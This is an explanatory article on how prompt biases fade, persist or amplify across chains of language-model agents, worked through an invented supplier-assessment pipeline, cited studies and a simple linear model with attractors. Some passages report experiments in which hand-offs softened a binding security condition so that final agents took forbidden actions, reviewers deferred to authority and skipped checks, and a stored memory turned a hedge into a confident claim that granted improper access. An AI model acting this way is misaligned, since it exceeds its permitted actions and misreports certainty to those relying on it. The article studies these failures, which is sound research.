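# How small prompt biases grow, persist or fade along chains of language-model agents

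## What does it mean for a prompt bias to be amplified along a chain?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers steer it with a prompt, a set of written instructions whose wording affects the output. A model instructed to look out for risks will tend to write more about risks than the same model without that instruction. This tendency is a prompt bias. When developers link several models so that each works on the previous one's text, a slight bias in the first text becomes part of what all the later models work from. The bias may fade along the chain, or it may be amplified until the last text differs a good deal from what it would otherwise have been.

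### A chain of three agents

Suppose a company is thinking of changing its packaging supplier. A manager sets up three agents. The researcher gathers information about the new supplier and writes notes. The analyst reads the notes and writes an assessment. The writer turns the assessment into one page for the manager, who decides whether to switch.

An agent here is any language model with a role, instructions and an input, whose output goes to a person, a program or another agent. The system prompt is the part of the instructions that the developer writes once and the model receives before every input. Agents form a chain, or pipeline, when the output of one becomes the input of the next, and each point where text passes between agents is a hand-off. In a chain that runs from a researcher to an analyst to a writer, the researcher is upstream of the analyst and the writer is downstream.

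Some authors define "agent" more strictly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues reserve the word for systems that repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By their definition, the writer above is only a step in a workflow, because it takes in one text and returns another. The distinction matters little here, because fixed workflows show some of the same failures, as they noted in their earlier report for the same department, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

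Chains of this kind are still fairly rare in business. Reid and colleagues talked to insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and concluded in August 2026 that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. When a product uses agents in stages, each agent usually hands over to the next once and passes on the entire original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The packaging chain is more prone to misunderstanding because its writer sees the assessment but never the researcher's sources.

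### A bias is a difference between two runs

Suppose the developer adds one sentence to the researcher's system prompt, telling it to watch for anything that could go wrong. In the researcher's notes, 24 per cent of the sentences concern risks. Nobody can tell from the notes alone whether that is too many. If the supplier is short of cash and its only warehouse is on a flood plain, 24 per cent may be too few.

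The company can measure the effect of the added sentence by running the same chain on the same suppliers without it and counting again. If 20 per cent of the sentences in this second run, the neutral baseline, concern risks, the instruction accounts for a shift of 4 percentage points. One pair of runs is not enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, a study of bias in networks of five agents, also compared unbiased runs with one another. In three of their six model set-ups, the decisions varied substantially with no bias present. A prompt bias is a shift that remains after averaging over many inputs and many runs.

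A baseline is also needed when the bias concerns groups of people. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which school students would pass a course, and added an instruction to favour girls or boys to some of the prompts. Girls and boys in the data passed at different rates, so a gap in the predictions could not by itself show the instruction's effect. The researchers therefore ran each pipeline with and without the instruction, keeping everything else identical, and measured the effect as the fall in predicted failures for the favoured sex plus the rise for the other.

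"Neutral" means only that the suspect wording is absent, so the baseline run can be wrong and the shifted run can be nearer the truth. A cautious buyer may be right to want the extra sentence. Chataigner and colleagues likewise count every decision that changes, whether the prediction gets better or worse.

### What can become of four points

The analyst will write more about risk than the researcher does, with or without the added sentence, because weighing risks is part of an analyst's job. Each text therefore needs its own baseline. Suppose that in the neutral run risks take up 20 per cent of the researcher's sentences, 30 per cent of the analyst's and 25 per cent of the writer's. With the added sentence, the share might be 24 per cent in the researcher's notes and 34 per cent in the analyst's assessment. Both are 4 points above their baselines, so the bias has not grown between the two.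 The invented figures below are shifts from each text's baseline, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Researcher's notes | Analyst's assessment | Writer's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Amplification | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Repeated bias | 4 | 6 | 9 |

In the first three rows, only the researcher's prompt contains the added sentence, which makes it a one-off bias. Under amplification, the analyst receives notes shifted by 4 points and writes an assessment shifted by 6, perhaps because it treats the researcher's emphasis as evidence. The writer then increases the shift to 9. An agent's gain is the shift leaving it divided by the shift entering it, which is 1.5 for both agents here. A gain above 1 is amplification, and a gain below 1 is attenuation.

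The bottom row has the same figures but a different cause. Here the developer has pasted the sentence into all three prompts, as a team with a shared template easily might. The analyst passes on the researcher's 4 points and adds 2 of its own, and the writer passes on those 6 and adds 3. Neither agent enlarges the bias it received. Dividing 6 by 4 would still give 1.5, but that figure would be misleading because 2 of the 6 points come from the analyst's own prompt.

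Removing the sentence from the analyst's and the writer's prompts, while leaving it in the researcher's, separates the two cases, which closer study of the final page cannot do. The repeated bias falls back to 4, 4 and 4, while the amplified one stays at 4, 6 and 9. A model that all three agents share can also repeat a tendency. If the model tends towards caution whatever its prompt, that caution also appears in the neutral run, and the subtraction cancels it. The company would have to swap the model to see it.

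Published work uses "amplification" more loosely, which makes results hard to compare. For Wu and colleagues, a system amplifies bias if biasing several agents moves the outcome more than biasing any single one. The system in the bottom row of the table could meet that definition even though none of its agents enlarges the bias. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) compares the first and last agents in a network of seven and reports much more bias in the last, but the difference includes any bias of their own that the agents in between add. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) separates three events: a stereotyped answer emerges when one agent picks it, propagates when another agent switches to it, and amplifies when it becomes increasingly dominant across the group. This last measure reflects how widely an answer has spread more than how strong the bias is at the end of a chain.

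Findings differ on whether chains amplify bias. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced one agent's answer in a five-agent chain with a biased one, the effect on the model they examined most closely generally shrank from agent to agent. Whether a particular chain amplifies a bias therefore has to be tested.

### Neither a false fact nor an attack

Practitioners already have names for failures that travel between agents. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues lists six, for systems in which one organisation controls every agent:

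- cascading reliability failures, where one agent makes an error and the others build on it;
- inter-agent communication failures, where a message loses something or the receiver misreads it;
- monoculture collapse, where agents built on similar models share the same blind spots;
- conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's view when they should be checking it;
- deficient theory of mind, where an agent misjudges what the others know or are about to do;
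- mixed motive dynamics, where agents with separate goals produce a poor result together.

They illustrate a cascade with a supply chain. A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks in three states. This example is invented, but something similar happened in a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe in the 2026 report. One agent made up a list of 93 contacts, a second created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents spent four days looking for the contents.

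In both stories, somebody could have found the mistake by going back to the chart or the missing list. A prompt bias may not be detectable this way. The added sentence may change only how many risks the researcher's notes include and how prominently they appear. Each risk can still be real and properly sourced, so checking the facts one by one would find no error.

Two other invented cases in the 2025 report come closer. In one, an agent that manages a power grid accurately reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal, and the surge in demand brings the substation down. In the other, a panel of agents is planning a product launch. One agent with a strong preference for social media campaigns speaks early, the rest go along with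 it, and trade shows drop out of the plan, although no agent has said anything false about social media. This is very like a prompt bias, except that the agents on a panel can answer one another, while a chain runs one way.

The 2026 report regroups the failures, and a prompt bias resembles two of the four it lists under propagation but fits neither definition. Like a cascading failure, a prompt bias starts at a definite place and moves down the line, but a cascade needs an initial error by a single agent and a prompt bias doesn't. In that respect it is closer to a newer entry, shared-understanding drift, which "has neither a seed error nor a decision point". But drift, as Reid and colleagues define it, comes from agents that keep adapting to one another in a shared environment, whereas a chain can carry a bias in a single pass.

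Their list of risk factors fits the packaging chain better than their list of failures does. The risk factors include hand-offs in free-form text, stages that share a model or a prompt, and the lack of any check on the final output against the user's overall task. The packaging chain uses free-form hand-offs and has no such check, and a house template would give its stages a shared prompt.

A prompt bias can also arise without an attacker. The 2025 report leaves adversarial scenarios out of its scope, and a compliance department might well request the instruction to watch for risks. In much of the experimental work, researchers plant the bias deliberately so that they can control it. That work is still informative because downstream agents receive only text, whatever the motive behind it. However, the planted material tends to be cruder. Chataigner and colleagues, for example, inserted justifications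 stating outright that a candidate could not earn a high salary because she was a woman. A later agent may recognise and reject that more easily than a few extra sentences about warehouses.

### Why tests of single agents can miss it

Suppose the company tests its three agents separately before connecting them, and accepts a shift of up to 5 points from each. The researcher shows a shift of 4 and passes. The analyst, whose prompt is clean, shows no shift when given neutral notes, and neither does the writer when given neutral input. All three pass, but in the amplifying case the page that reaches the manager is 9 points off. The company never tested the analyst on tilted notes, so it could not tell how the analyst would respond to them.

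Chataigner and colleagues argue that in hiring, a tool that screens CVs and an assistant that helps the recruiter evaluate candidates can each pass its own audit while bias appears or grows between them. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had language models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compared the accuracy for men and women. Individually, three models had gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115. Together, their gap was 0.133 in one discussion format and 0.136 in another. A different trio, with individual gaps of 0.095, 0.108 and 0.109, had group gaps of 0.092 and 0.077, both smaller than any member's own gap.

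These trios were discussion groups rather than chains, and neither proves much alone, because with 488 people in the test set a change of two hundredths may reflect only a few answers. Still, the models' individual gaps were nearly the same size in both trios, yet the gap grew in one trio and shrank in the other, and the individual scores didn't predict which would happen.

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In 2026 they advised testing all the agents together, assembled as they will run in use. They also hold that testing an agent with a reworded prompt is, in effect, testing a different agent. By that reasoning, an edit to the researcher's prompt in a chain invalidates earlier tests of the full pipeline, even if the analyst and the writer are unchanged.

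Reading the logs afterwards may not help either. The 2026 report describes "diffuse causation", where harm results from many individually reasonable actions and an investigator finds no decisive step. Here, the researcher listed real risks, the analyst weighed the risks it was given, and the writer summarised the assessment. With a prompt bias, the company can at least delete the suspect sentence, rerun the chain many times, and see whether the manager's page changes.

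## How does a later agent enlarge a slight tendency?

If the manager's page has shifted further from its baseline than the researcher's notes have, the analyst or the writer has enlarged the shift. Seven mechanisms could cause this, and several can act in the same hand-off. Most of them can also shrink a shift or leave it unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on planted errors or weakened instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt biases.

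### Selection

An agent that shortens a text can enlarge a slight tendency through what it leaves out. Suppose the researcher writes: "3 of 40 trial deliveries were late. The only warehouse is on a flood plain. Prices are 8 per cent lower. Two existing customers are satisfied. The factory passed its last audit." The analyst passes on: "Late trial deliveries and a warehouse on a flood plain count against the supplier. Its prices are 8 per cent lower." Every statement is still true, but risks now make up two of three findings instead of two of five. The writer can't restore the satisfied customers or the audit because it never sees the researcher's notes.

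Whether this enlarges a prompt bias depends on how the analyst chooses what to keep. If it drops good and bad findings in equal proportion, the share of risks stays the same. The share rises if the analyst keeps whatever comes first or takes up the most space, because an instruction to watch for risks may have put them first or given them more space.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain that turned technical product reports into advertisements. An engineer agent interpreted the report, an advertising designer agent wrote copy from the interpretation, and a product manager agent polished the copy. Only the engineer agent saw the report. Over 15 runs, the researchers counted 61 departures from the original reports, of which 32 were omissions. Their scoring scale includes, as an example of a serious omission, an advertisement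 that calls a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. Such an omission removes a warning, so an advertising chain might well shrink a bias towards mentioning risks.

Agents can also lose conclusions they have worked out themselves. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well agents pass on rules they had to discover, and found a loss at the hand-off in all six models.

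### Lost numbers and hedges

The researcher writes, "3 of 40 trial deliveries were late, possibly because of a port strike." The analyst writes, "Late deliveries are a notable concern." The writer cannot tell whether 3 deliveries were late or 30, and does not learn that a port strike may have been the cause. If the rest of the assessment focuses on risk, the writer may choose the more alarming reading.

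Something similar happens when agents store notes for later use. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the step that condensed a conversation into stored facts rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated assertion. An agent then relied on that assertion and gave a user access they should not have had. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a representation of the agent's internal state to preserve its doubt during the hand-off, and argues that adding a confidence score to each message would not solve the problem.

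Vaguer wording can also weaken a warning. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,296 runs in which a reviewing agent had correctly spotted an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval, that should have stopped an action. A model then rewrote the finding for the agent that would act. When the model simulated several rounds of compression in a single response, 97.2 per cent of hand-offs no longer presented the condition as binding. One hand-off still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. When the researchers passed the reviewer's finding on directly, the condition remained binding every time.

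*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the most detailed account of a fact changing form. In its chain, a researcher took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, for example by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent. In their illustration, the analyst uses a false cost of $71.2 billion to calculate a growth rate of 8.3 per cent, the writer turns that into a sentence about "cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves it. A language model working without the filings flagged 72.0 per cent of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9 per cent in the reviewer's.

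In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar placed an automatic number check at each hand-off and measured the share of errors it missed, which they called the escape probability. This was 24.6 per cent between researcher and analyst, 48.3 per cent between analyst and writer, and 89.3 per cent between writer and reviewer. The last figure probably overstates how hard it is to detect an error in a narrative. The checks also sent corrections downstream, so only about a quarter of the 346 planted figures were still in the writer's text, but the reported margin of error fits a rate calculated over all 346. This suggests that figures no longer in the text were counted as missed errors. In the experiment without corrections, the language model's detection rate fell by only 2.3 percentage points at the hand-off to the reviewer, and the number check's rose by 2.1.

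Even with no checks, only 60.7 per cent of the planted figures were still present at the end, although some of the others may have survived as ratios calculated from them. These results all concern false figures, so it is an inference that a tilt in emphasis also becomes harder to notice once a list of findings has been turned into prose.

### Double counting

The researcher writes: "3 of 40 trial deliveries were late. Delivery risk is high." The analyst writes: "Two findings point to delivery problems: the late trial deliveries, and the researcher's view that delivery risk is high." But the researcher's view is based on the late deliveries, so the analyst has counted them twice.

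Some invented numbers show how this affects a slight bias. Suppose that 10 per cent of such suppliers run into serious delivery trouble, or odds of 1 to 9, and that late trial deliveries are three times as common among these suppliers as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, late trial deliveries triple the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If the analyst triples the odds again because of the researcher's view, they become 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If the writer then triples them because of the analyst's view, they become 27 to 9, or 75 per cent.

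All this happens in the neutral run. In the run with the added sentence, the late deliveries seem like slightly stronger evidence, so each count multiplies the odds by 3.3.

| Text | Neutral run | With the added sentence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 25.0% | 26.8% | 1.8 points |
| Analyst's assessment | 50.0% | 54.8% | 4.8 points |
| Writer's page | 75.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 points |

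The shift grows from 1.8 points to 5.0, so the chain has amplified the prompt bias. However, most of the rise to 80 per cent does not come from the prompt and would remain if the company deleted the sentence.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a reader receiving many reports based on the same piece of evidence. A reader that assumed the reports were independent grew more overconfident with each one, while a reader that allowed for their common origin stayed close to the right level of confidence. The simulation does not show how often language models wrongly assume independence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of repeated evidence depends on the state of the model receiving it, so a fixed multiplier like the one above is a simplification.

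### Deference to a role or title

An unsigned comment reads, "The flood plain rules this supplier out." The writer reports, "One comment objects to the flood plain, but the supplier is insured." If the same comment arrives under the heading "Senior risk officer", the writer may instead repeat its claim as fact and leave out the insurance.

Huang and colleagues tested this with five agents that handled a clinical case in turn. The first added risk scores, and the second applied medical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment. A third, prompted to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, then recommended a wrong one. An auditor checked the case, and a summariser issued the final plan. When the auditor's and summariser's prompts did not present the clinician as an authority, the final plan followed the wrong recommendation in 0 of 10 runs. When their prompts described the clinician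 as highly experienced, the plan followed it in 10 of 10, even though those prompts also included a warning that authorities can be wrong.

With ten runs per condition in a single scenario, the experiment can't show how common such a reversal is. It also doesn't show that a title inside a message would have the same effect, because the cue was in the later agents' own prompts. Without the cue, those agents removed a strong bias completely.

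*EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company settings, gave reviewing agents the same wrong conclusion, word for word, from a vice-president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabelled agent. The reviewers opened 140 evidence records when it came from the vice-president and between 178 and 182 when it came from any other sender. Most of the checks they skipped were of the one record that would have settled the matter. The vice-president also controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, so the study tested power as well as rank.

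*Belief in Authority* (2026) traced the effect in discussions between agents to the role labels themselves. Agents with authoritative roles held their positions while the others gave way, and expertise influenced agents more than formal office did. In a one-way chain, an upstream agent always holds its position because later agents cannot reply to it. Confident wording may also influence agents without any title attached. In *Manufactured Confidence*, whether agents acted on a false claim about a user's access rights depended on how certain the claim sounded, regardless of its source.

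### Reinterpretation through the agent's own role

The researcher writes, "The warehouse is on a flood plain. It has not flooded in 30 years." An analyst assigned to assess threats writes, "A flood could stop all deliveries." An analyst looking for savings might have mentioned the 30 years without a flood and left out the flood plain.

The baseline already includes the threat assessor's usual attention to threats, so the role amplifies a prompt bias only if the analyst expands on the extra material. For example, if the analyst writes a three-sentence scenario for every risk in the notes, one additional risk from the researcher adds three sentences to the assessment.

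The advertising chain offers some support. Of its 61 departures from the product reports, 24 were exaggerations, as one would expect from an agent whose job is to sell. But Huang and colleagues kept the same roles throughout, so we can't tell how much the role itself contributed. Sun and colleagues found that when the hand-off fitted an unmet condition into an existing plan, the condition lost its force in 65.3 per cent of cases. For instance, a missing authorisation became a check that the next agent could make at its discretion. Both results come from roles that push towards getting something done, so we can infer little from them about what a cautious role would do with a cautious message.

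### Thresholds

Suppose the writer has instructions to reject any supplier with a risk score above 60. It turns a score of 58 into "Recommended" and a score of 62 into "Not recommended", so a four-point shift reverses the advice. The manager can't tell a score of 62 from one of 95. A rise from 30 to 34 would have changed nothing. A threshold therefore removes most small shifts and greatly enlarges a few.

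No published experiment appears to have varied the size of a shift to find how large it must be to change a later agent's decision. The nearest evidence again comes from Sun and colleagues. Light summarising weakened the unmet condition in 25.0 per cent of hand-offs, but the final agent never took the forbidden action. Ordinary hand-offs weakened the condition every time, and the final agent took the forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of runs. With compressed hand-offs, it did so in 83.3 per cent. These procedures differed in several ways, so the results don't show how a steadily growing shift affects the decision.

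In another comparison, adding an explicit stop label to the weakened hand-offs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while restoring only the description of what was missing left it at 73.4 per cent. The researchers had in effect built a threshold into the task by instructing the final agent to treat explicit blockers as binding and caveats as optional.

### A model that all the agents share

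The analyst receives "The supplier may struggle at busy times" and writes "The supplier is likely to struggle at busy times." If the writer runs on the same model, it may strengthen the claim again, to "The supplier will struggle at busy times."

A later agent can enlarge a slight tendency only if it responds more readily to messages that suit its leaning. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports a similar effect, in which models adopted an outside source's errors more often when those errors matched answers the models already found plausible. If each agent instead adds the same push whatever it receives, that push also appears in the neutral run and cancels out when the two runs are compared. A shared model could even shrink the shift from a prompt if it draws every text towards the same typical level of caution, known as an attractor.

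Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Reid and colleagues quote its finding that, across more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time.

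Evidence on leanings is weaker than evidence on errors. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits, which did not include emphasis on risk. The developers ranked in a fairly consistent order on traits where one end of the scale is a clear failing, such as flattery, but not on traits that measured opinions. Models from the same developer often differed from each other about as much as the developers did.

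Bosnjakovic also cites an experiment by Li, Gao and Wang in which a chain combining two different models still amplified bias, at a rate between those of chains built from either model alone. Sharing a model therefore can't fully explain the amplification.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

Reid and colleagues, citing Barrak's *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), say that later agents correct only a small fraction of upstream errors, which would make these mechanisms matter more. Barrak gave multiple-choice questions to chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Depending on the model and the role, executors and critics corrected 1.27 to 10.01 per cent of answers and changed 0.25 to 1.90 per cent from right to wrong.

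The repair rates are apparently shares of all answers, including those that were already right, which makes them look tiny. On that reading, they exactly account for the fall in errors on the AGIEval exam questions, one of Barrak's three question sets. Comparing the planners' total errors with the wrong answers left at the end of the traceable chains gives a better idea of how much the later agents corrected.

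| Question set | Planners' errors | Wrong final answers | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 377 | 228 | 40% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 478 | 436 | 9% |
| All three | 901 | 692 | 23% |

Most errors did survive, but on two of the sets the later agents removed about two in five.

Like Singh and Pawar, Barrak studied errors, so applying the results to a prompt bias is again an inference. Barrak's chains had two advantages over the packaging chain, since every question had a correct answer and every agent could see the question. The packaging writer sees only the assessment, and a tilt in emphasis may contain no error for it to correct.

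## When does a bias grow, level off or fade?

Whatever the mechanism, the size of a shift after a hand-off depends on how much of the incoming shift the agent passes on and how much its own prompt adds. A model with only these two parameters is enough to show why the same small prompt bias can die out in one chain and grow severalfold in another.

### A model with two numbers

For each agent in the chain, suppose that

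shift out = a + s × shift in

where s is the share of the incoming shift that the agent passes on and a is the push that its own prompt adds. Take s = 0.9 and an analyst that receives notes with a shift of 2 points. If its prompt is clean, a is zero and its assessment has a shift of 1.8 points. If its prompt also contains the suspect sentence, and the sentence adds 2 points, the shift is 3.8. For an agent with a clean prompt, s is the same thing as the gain.

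With a one-off bias, only the first agent adds a push, of size a. Each later agent multiplies the shift by s, so after n agents it is a × sⁿ⁻¹.

With a repeated bias, every agent adds a push. The last text contains the last agent's push in full, the previous agent's push multiplied by s, the one before that multiplied by s², and so on back to the first agent:

total = a + as + as² + … + asⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying this sum by s and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except a and asⁿ. So the total times (1 − s) equals a(1 − sⁿ), which gives

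total = a(1 − sⁿ)/(1 − s)

If s is between 0 and 1, sⁿ shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the total levels off at a/(1 − s). If s is 1, the total is n times a.

The table gives the shift after five agents for a push of 2 points.

| Share passed on (s) | One-off bias | Repeated bias | Limit of the repeated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 8.19 | 20 |
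| 1.0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 1.2 | 4.15 | 14.88 | none |

A one-off bias grows only if s is above 1, but a repeated bias accumulates even when every agent dampens the shift it receives. If s is 0.9 and each agent adds 2 points, each later agent removes a tenth of the incoming shift, but the fifth text has still shifted about four times as far as the first. The shift levels off at 20 points, where the tenth that an agent removes equals the 2 points it adds.

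Few real chains would get near that limit. At s = 0.9, the bias passes half the limit after seven agents and nine tenths after 22. The exact value of s matters less over a short chain. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the limit, from 10 points to 40, but raises the repeated bias after five agents only from 6.7 points to 9.0. Putting the sentence in all five prompts instead of one makes a bigger difference.

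Agents with different jobs will have different values of s. A one-off bias is multiplied by each agent's s as it moves along the chain. If the analyst passes on 1.5 times what it receives and the writer 0.6 times, a shift of 2 points in the researcher's notes becomes 3 in the assessment and 1.8 on the manager's page. The bias ends up smaller than it began, even though the analyst amplifies it.

### Ceilings, thresholds and longer memories

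The formula can give a share of sentences above 100 per cent, which is impossible. With a baseline of 25 per cent, a repeated push of 2 points and s = 1.2, risks would take up 104 per cent of the twelfth text. Actual growth has to slow as the share nears 100 per cent, so a value of s measured on small shifts will overstate the growth of large ones. For probabilities, one remedy is to do the sums in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit. A push of 0.4 on that scale moves a probability of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent, but one of 90 per cent only to about 93 per cent.

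Thresholds cause a different problem, because a shift either reverses the advice on a supplier or changes nothing, so no single value of s fits every case. Across many suppliers, though, the number of changed recommendations grows roughly in proportion to the shift. Among 100 suppliers whose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, a shift of 4 points changes the advice on about four and a shift of 8 on about eight. The model can therefore predict the overall rejection rate correctly while being wrong about each supplier.

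The formula also assumes that an agent reads only the text just before it, but some developers give every agent the full history. Suppose each agent passes on 0.6 of the shift in the previous text and 0.3 of the shift in the researcher's notes, and only the researcher's prompt adds the push of 2 points. The shifts are then 2, 1.8, 1.68, 1.61 and 1.56, and they level off at 1.5. A one-off bias would normally fade to nothing when s is below 1, but this one persists because every later agent rereads the biased notes. With shares of 0.7 and 0.5, the shift would grow from 2 towards 3.33, although neither share is above 1. This is another form of the double counting described earlier.

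Rereading the supplier's original documents, which no prompt has biased, may also bring the agents' text closer to its baseline and lower s.

### Attractors in fifty-step chains

In the party game telephone, each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models play a version of it in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They started with 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. A model received one text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Another instance of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. With six models and five runs per text, this made 1,800 chains.

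One starting text was an angry comment that told its recipient they were no friend and called them ignorant and arrogant. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was a firm but civil message ending a friendship. In a second chain, GPT-3.5 wrote a new text inspired by the previous one at each step, and after 50 steps the result was a short essay on authentic relationships. In a third, it continued the previous text at each step, and the 50th output was close to a eulogy, addressed to a dear friend whose memory would never fade.

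The researchers used software to score every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. For each combination of model, task and property, they then fitted a straight line through the 100 chains:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

Suppose I is 5 and s is 0.8 for some property. A text that starts at 100 ends at 85, and one that starts at 0 ends at 5. Only a text that starts at 25 ends where it started, because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25. In general, this value is I/(1 − s), and if s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to it. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and call 1 − s its strength. At a strength of 1, all chains end at the same value wherever they began, while at a strength of 0 there is no pull.

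All the combinations had an attractor in this sense. Attractors were strongest when the instruction gave the model the most freedom. On the scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger when the model continued a text than when it rephrased one (95 per cent credible interval), and taking inspiration from a text fell in between. These tasks differ in more than freedom, so Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The attractors grew stronger as the permitted changes grew larger, except the attractor for length.

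Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. It fell quickly to almost nothing in nearly all the chains, perhaps because developers train their models to avoid it. Difficulty could look stable after one step but change a lot over many. A one-step test could also misidentify which model's text would be less toxic later in the chain. For one starting text, Mistral 7B wrote a less toxic version than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic.

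These strengths describe the combined effect of 50 steps, so they are a poor direct measure of one agent's effect. At a strength of 0.9, a tenth of the original difference between texts remains after 50 steps. If every step contributed equally, each agent would pass on 95.5 per cent of the difference it receives, and 79 per cent of the original difference would remain after five agents. The steps probably don't contribute equally, given how fast toxicity fell, but a strong attractor over 50 steps is still compatible with biases that persist through most of a short chain.

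The experiment had no neutral baseline in the sense used here, because Perez and colleagues didn't add a bias to any prompt. The link to prompt biases comes from the arithmetic. Suppose that for a single agent I is 2.5 and s is 0.9, so the share of sentences about risk moves towards 25 per cent. If only one prompt adds 2 points, the share moves away from its original path and then drifts back. If every prompt adds 2 points, I becomes 4.5 and the attractor moves to 45 per cent. This 20-point difference is the limit of the repeated bias in the table above.

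A straight line can also give only one attractor. In the two Llama models, positivity gathered around two separate values, so the line's attractor may be at a value that few texts have. If both values were real attractors, there would be a tipping point between them, and a slight push near it could decide which way a text went. Small differences would grow there even though the slope over the whole range was below 1. Perez and colleagues checked their method by predicting the texts at step 50 from the first ten steps, but they judged the match by eye.

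### Later work on repeated rewriting

The models in that experiment were all available by 2024 and are now several generations old, so the measured positions and strengths of the attractors are mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have estimated them again on models released in 2025 or 2026. Later studies have mostly been about what happens to the wording of a text when models keep rewriting it.

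Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found that the wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, a sentence about the American Senate alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection". On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between each paraphrase and the one two steps earlier was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts and when they alternated between four models, so mixing models does not guarantee that a chain will avoid a common attractor.

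With s between 0 and 1, the linear model can't produce a cycle like this, because it approaches its limit from one side. That matters less for a bias, since two wordings can alternate forever while the amount of risk in the text stays the same. Wang and colleagues also kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which may have helped the chains to settle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), where models drew their wording at random over 50 rephrasings, some chains entered short cycles and others kept drifting.

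*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) extended the rephrasing task of Perez and colleagues to longer chains, using 30 news documents. Although the models were told to preserve the full meaning, the texts quickly became less like the originals. They moved further from the originals when Llama and Mistral models took turns than when either worked alone, and furthest when a Gemma model joined them. The study measured distance from the original, not movement in a particular direction, and a chain can lose a great deal of information without becoming more cautious or more optimistic.

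### Do chains converge on what the model already believes?

An older theory may explain where attractors come from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. Each learner has a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

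They proved that if learners pick a language at random according to its updated probability, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges over the generations to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The effect of the starting sentences fades because they enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner.

The version with two languages is the same as the two-number model. Suppose each agent in a long chain judges the packaging supplier to be either risky or safe. An agent that reads a "safe" report switches to "risky" 10 per cent of the time, and an agent that reads a "risky" report switches to "safe" 30 per cent of the time. If p is the probability that one agent reports "risky", the probability for the next agent is 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.6p. So s is 0.6 and the limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 25 per cent.

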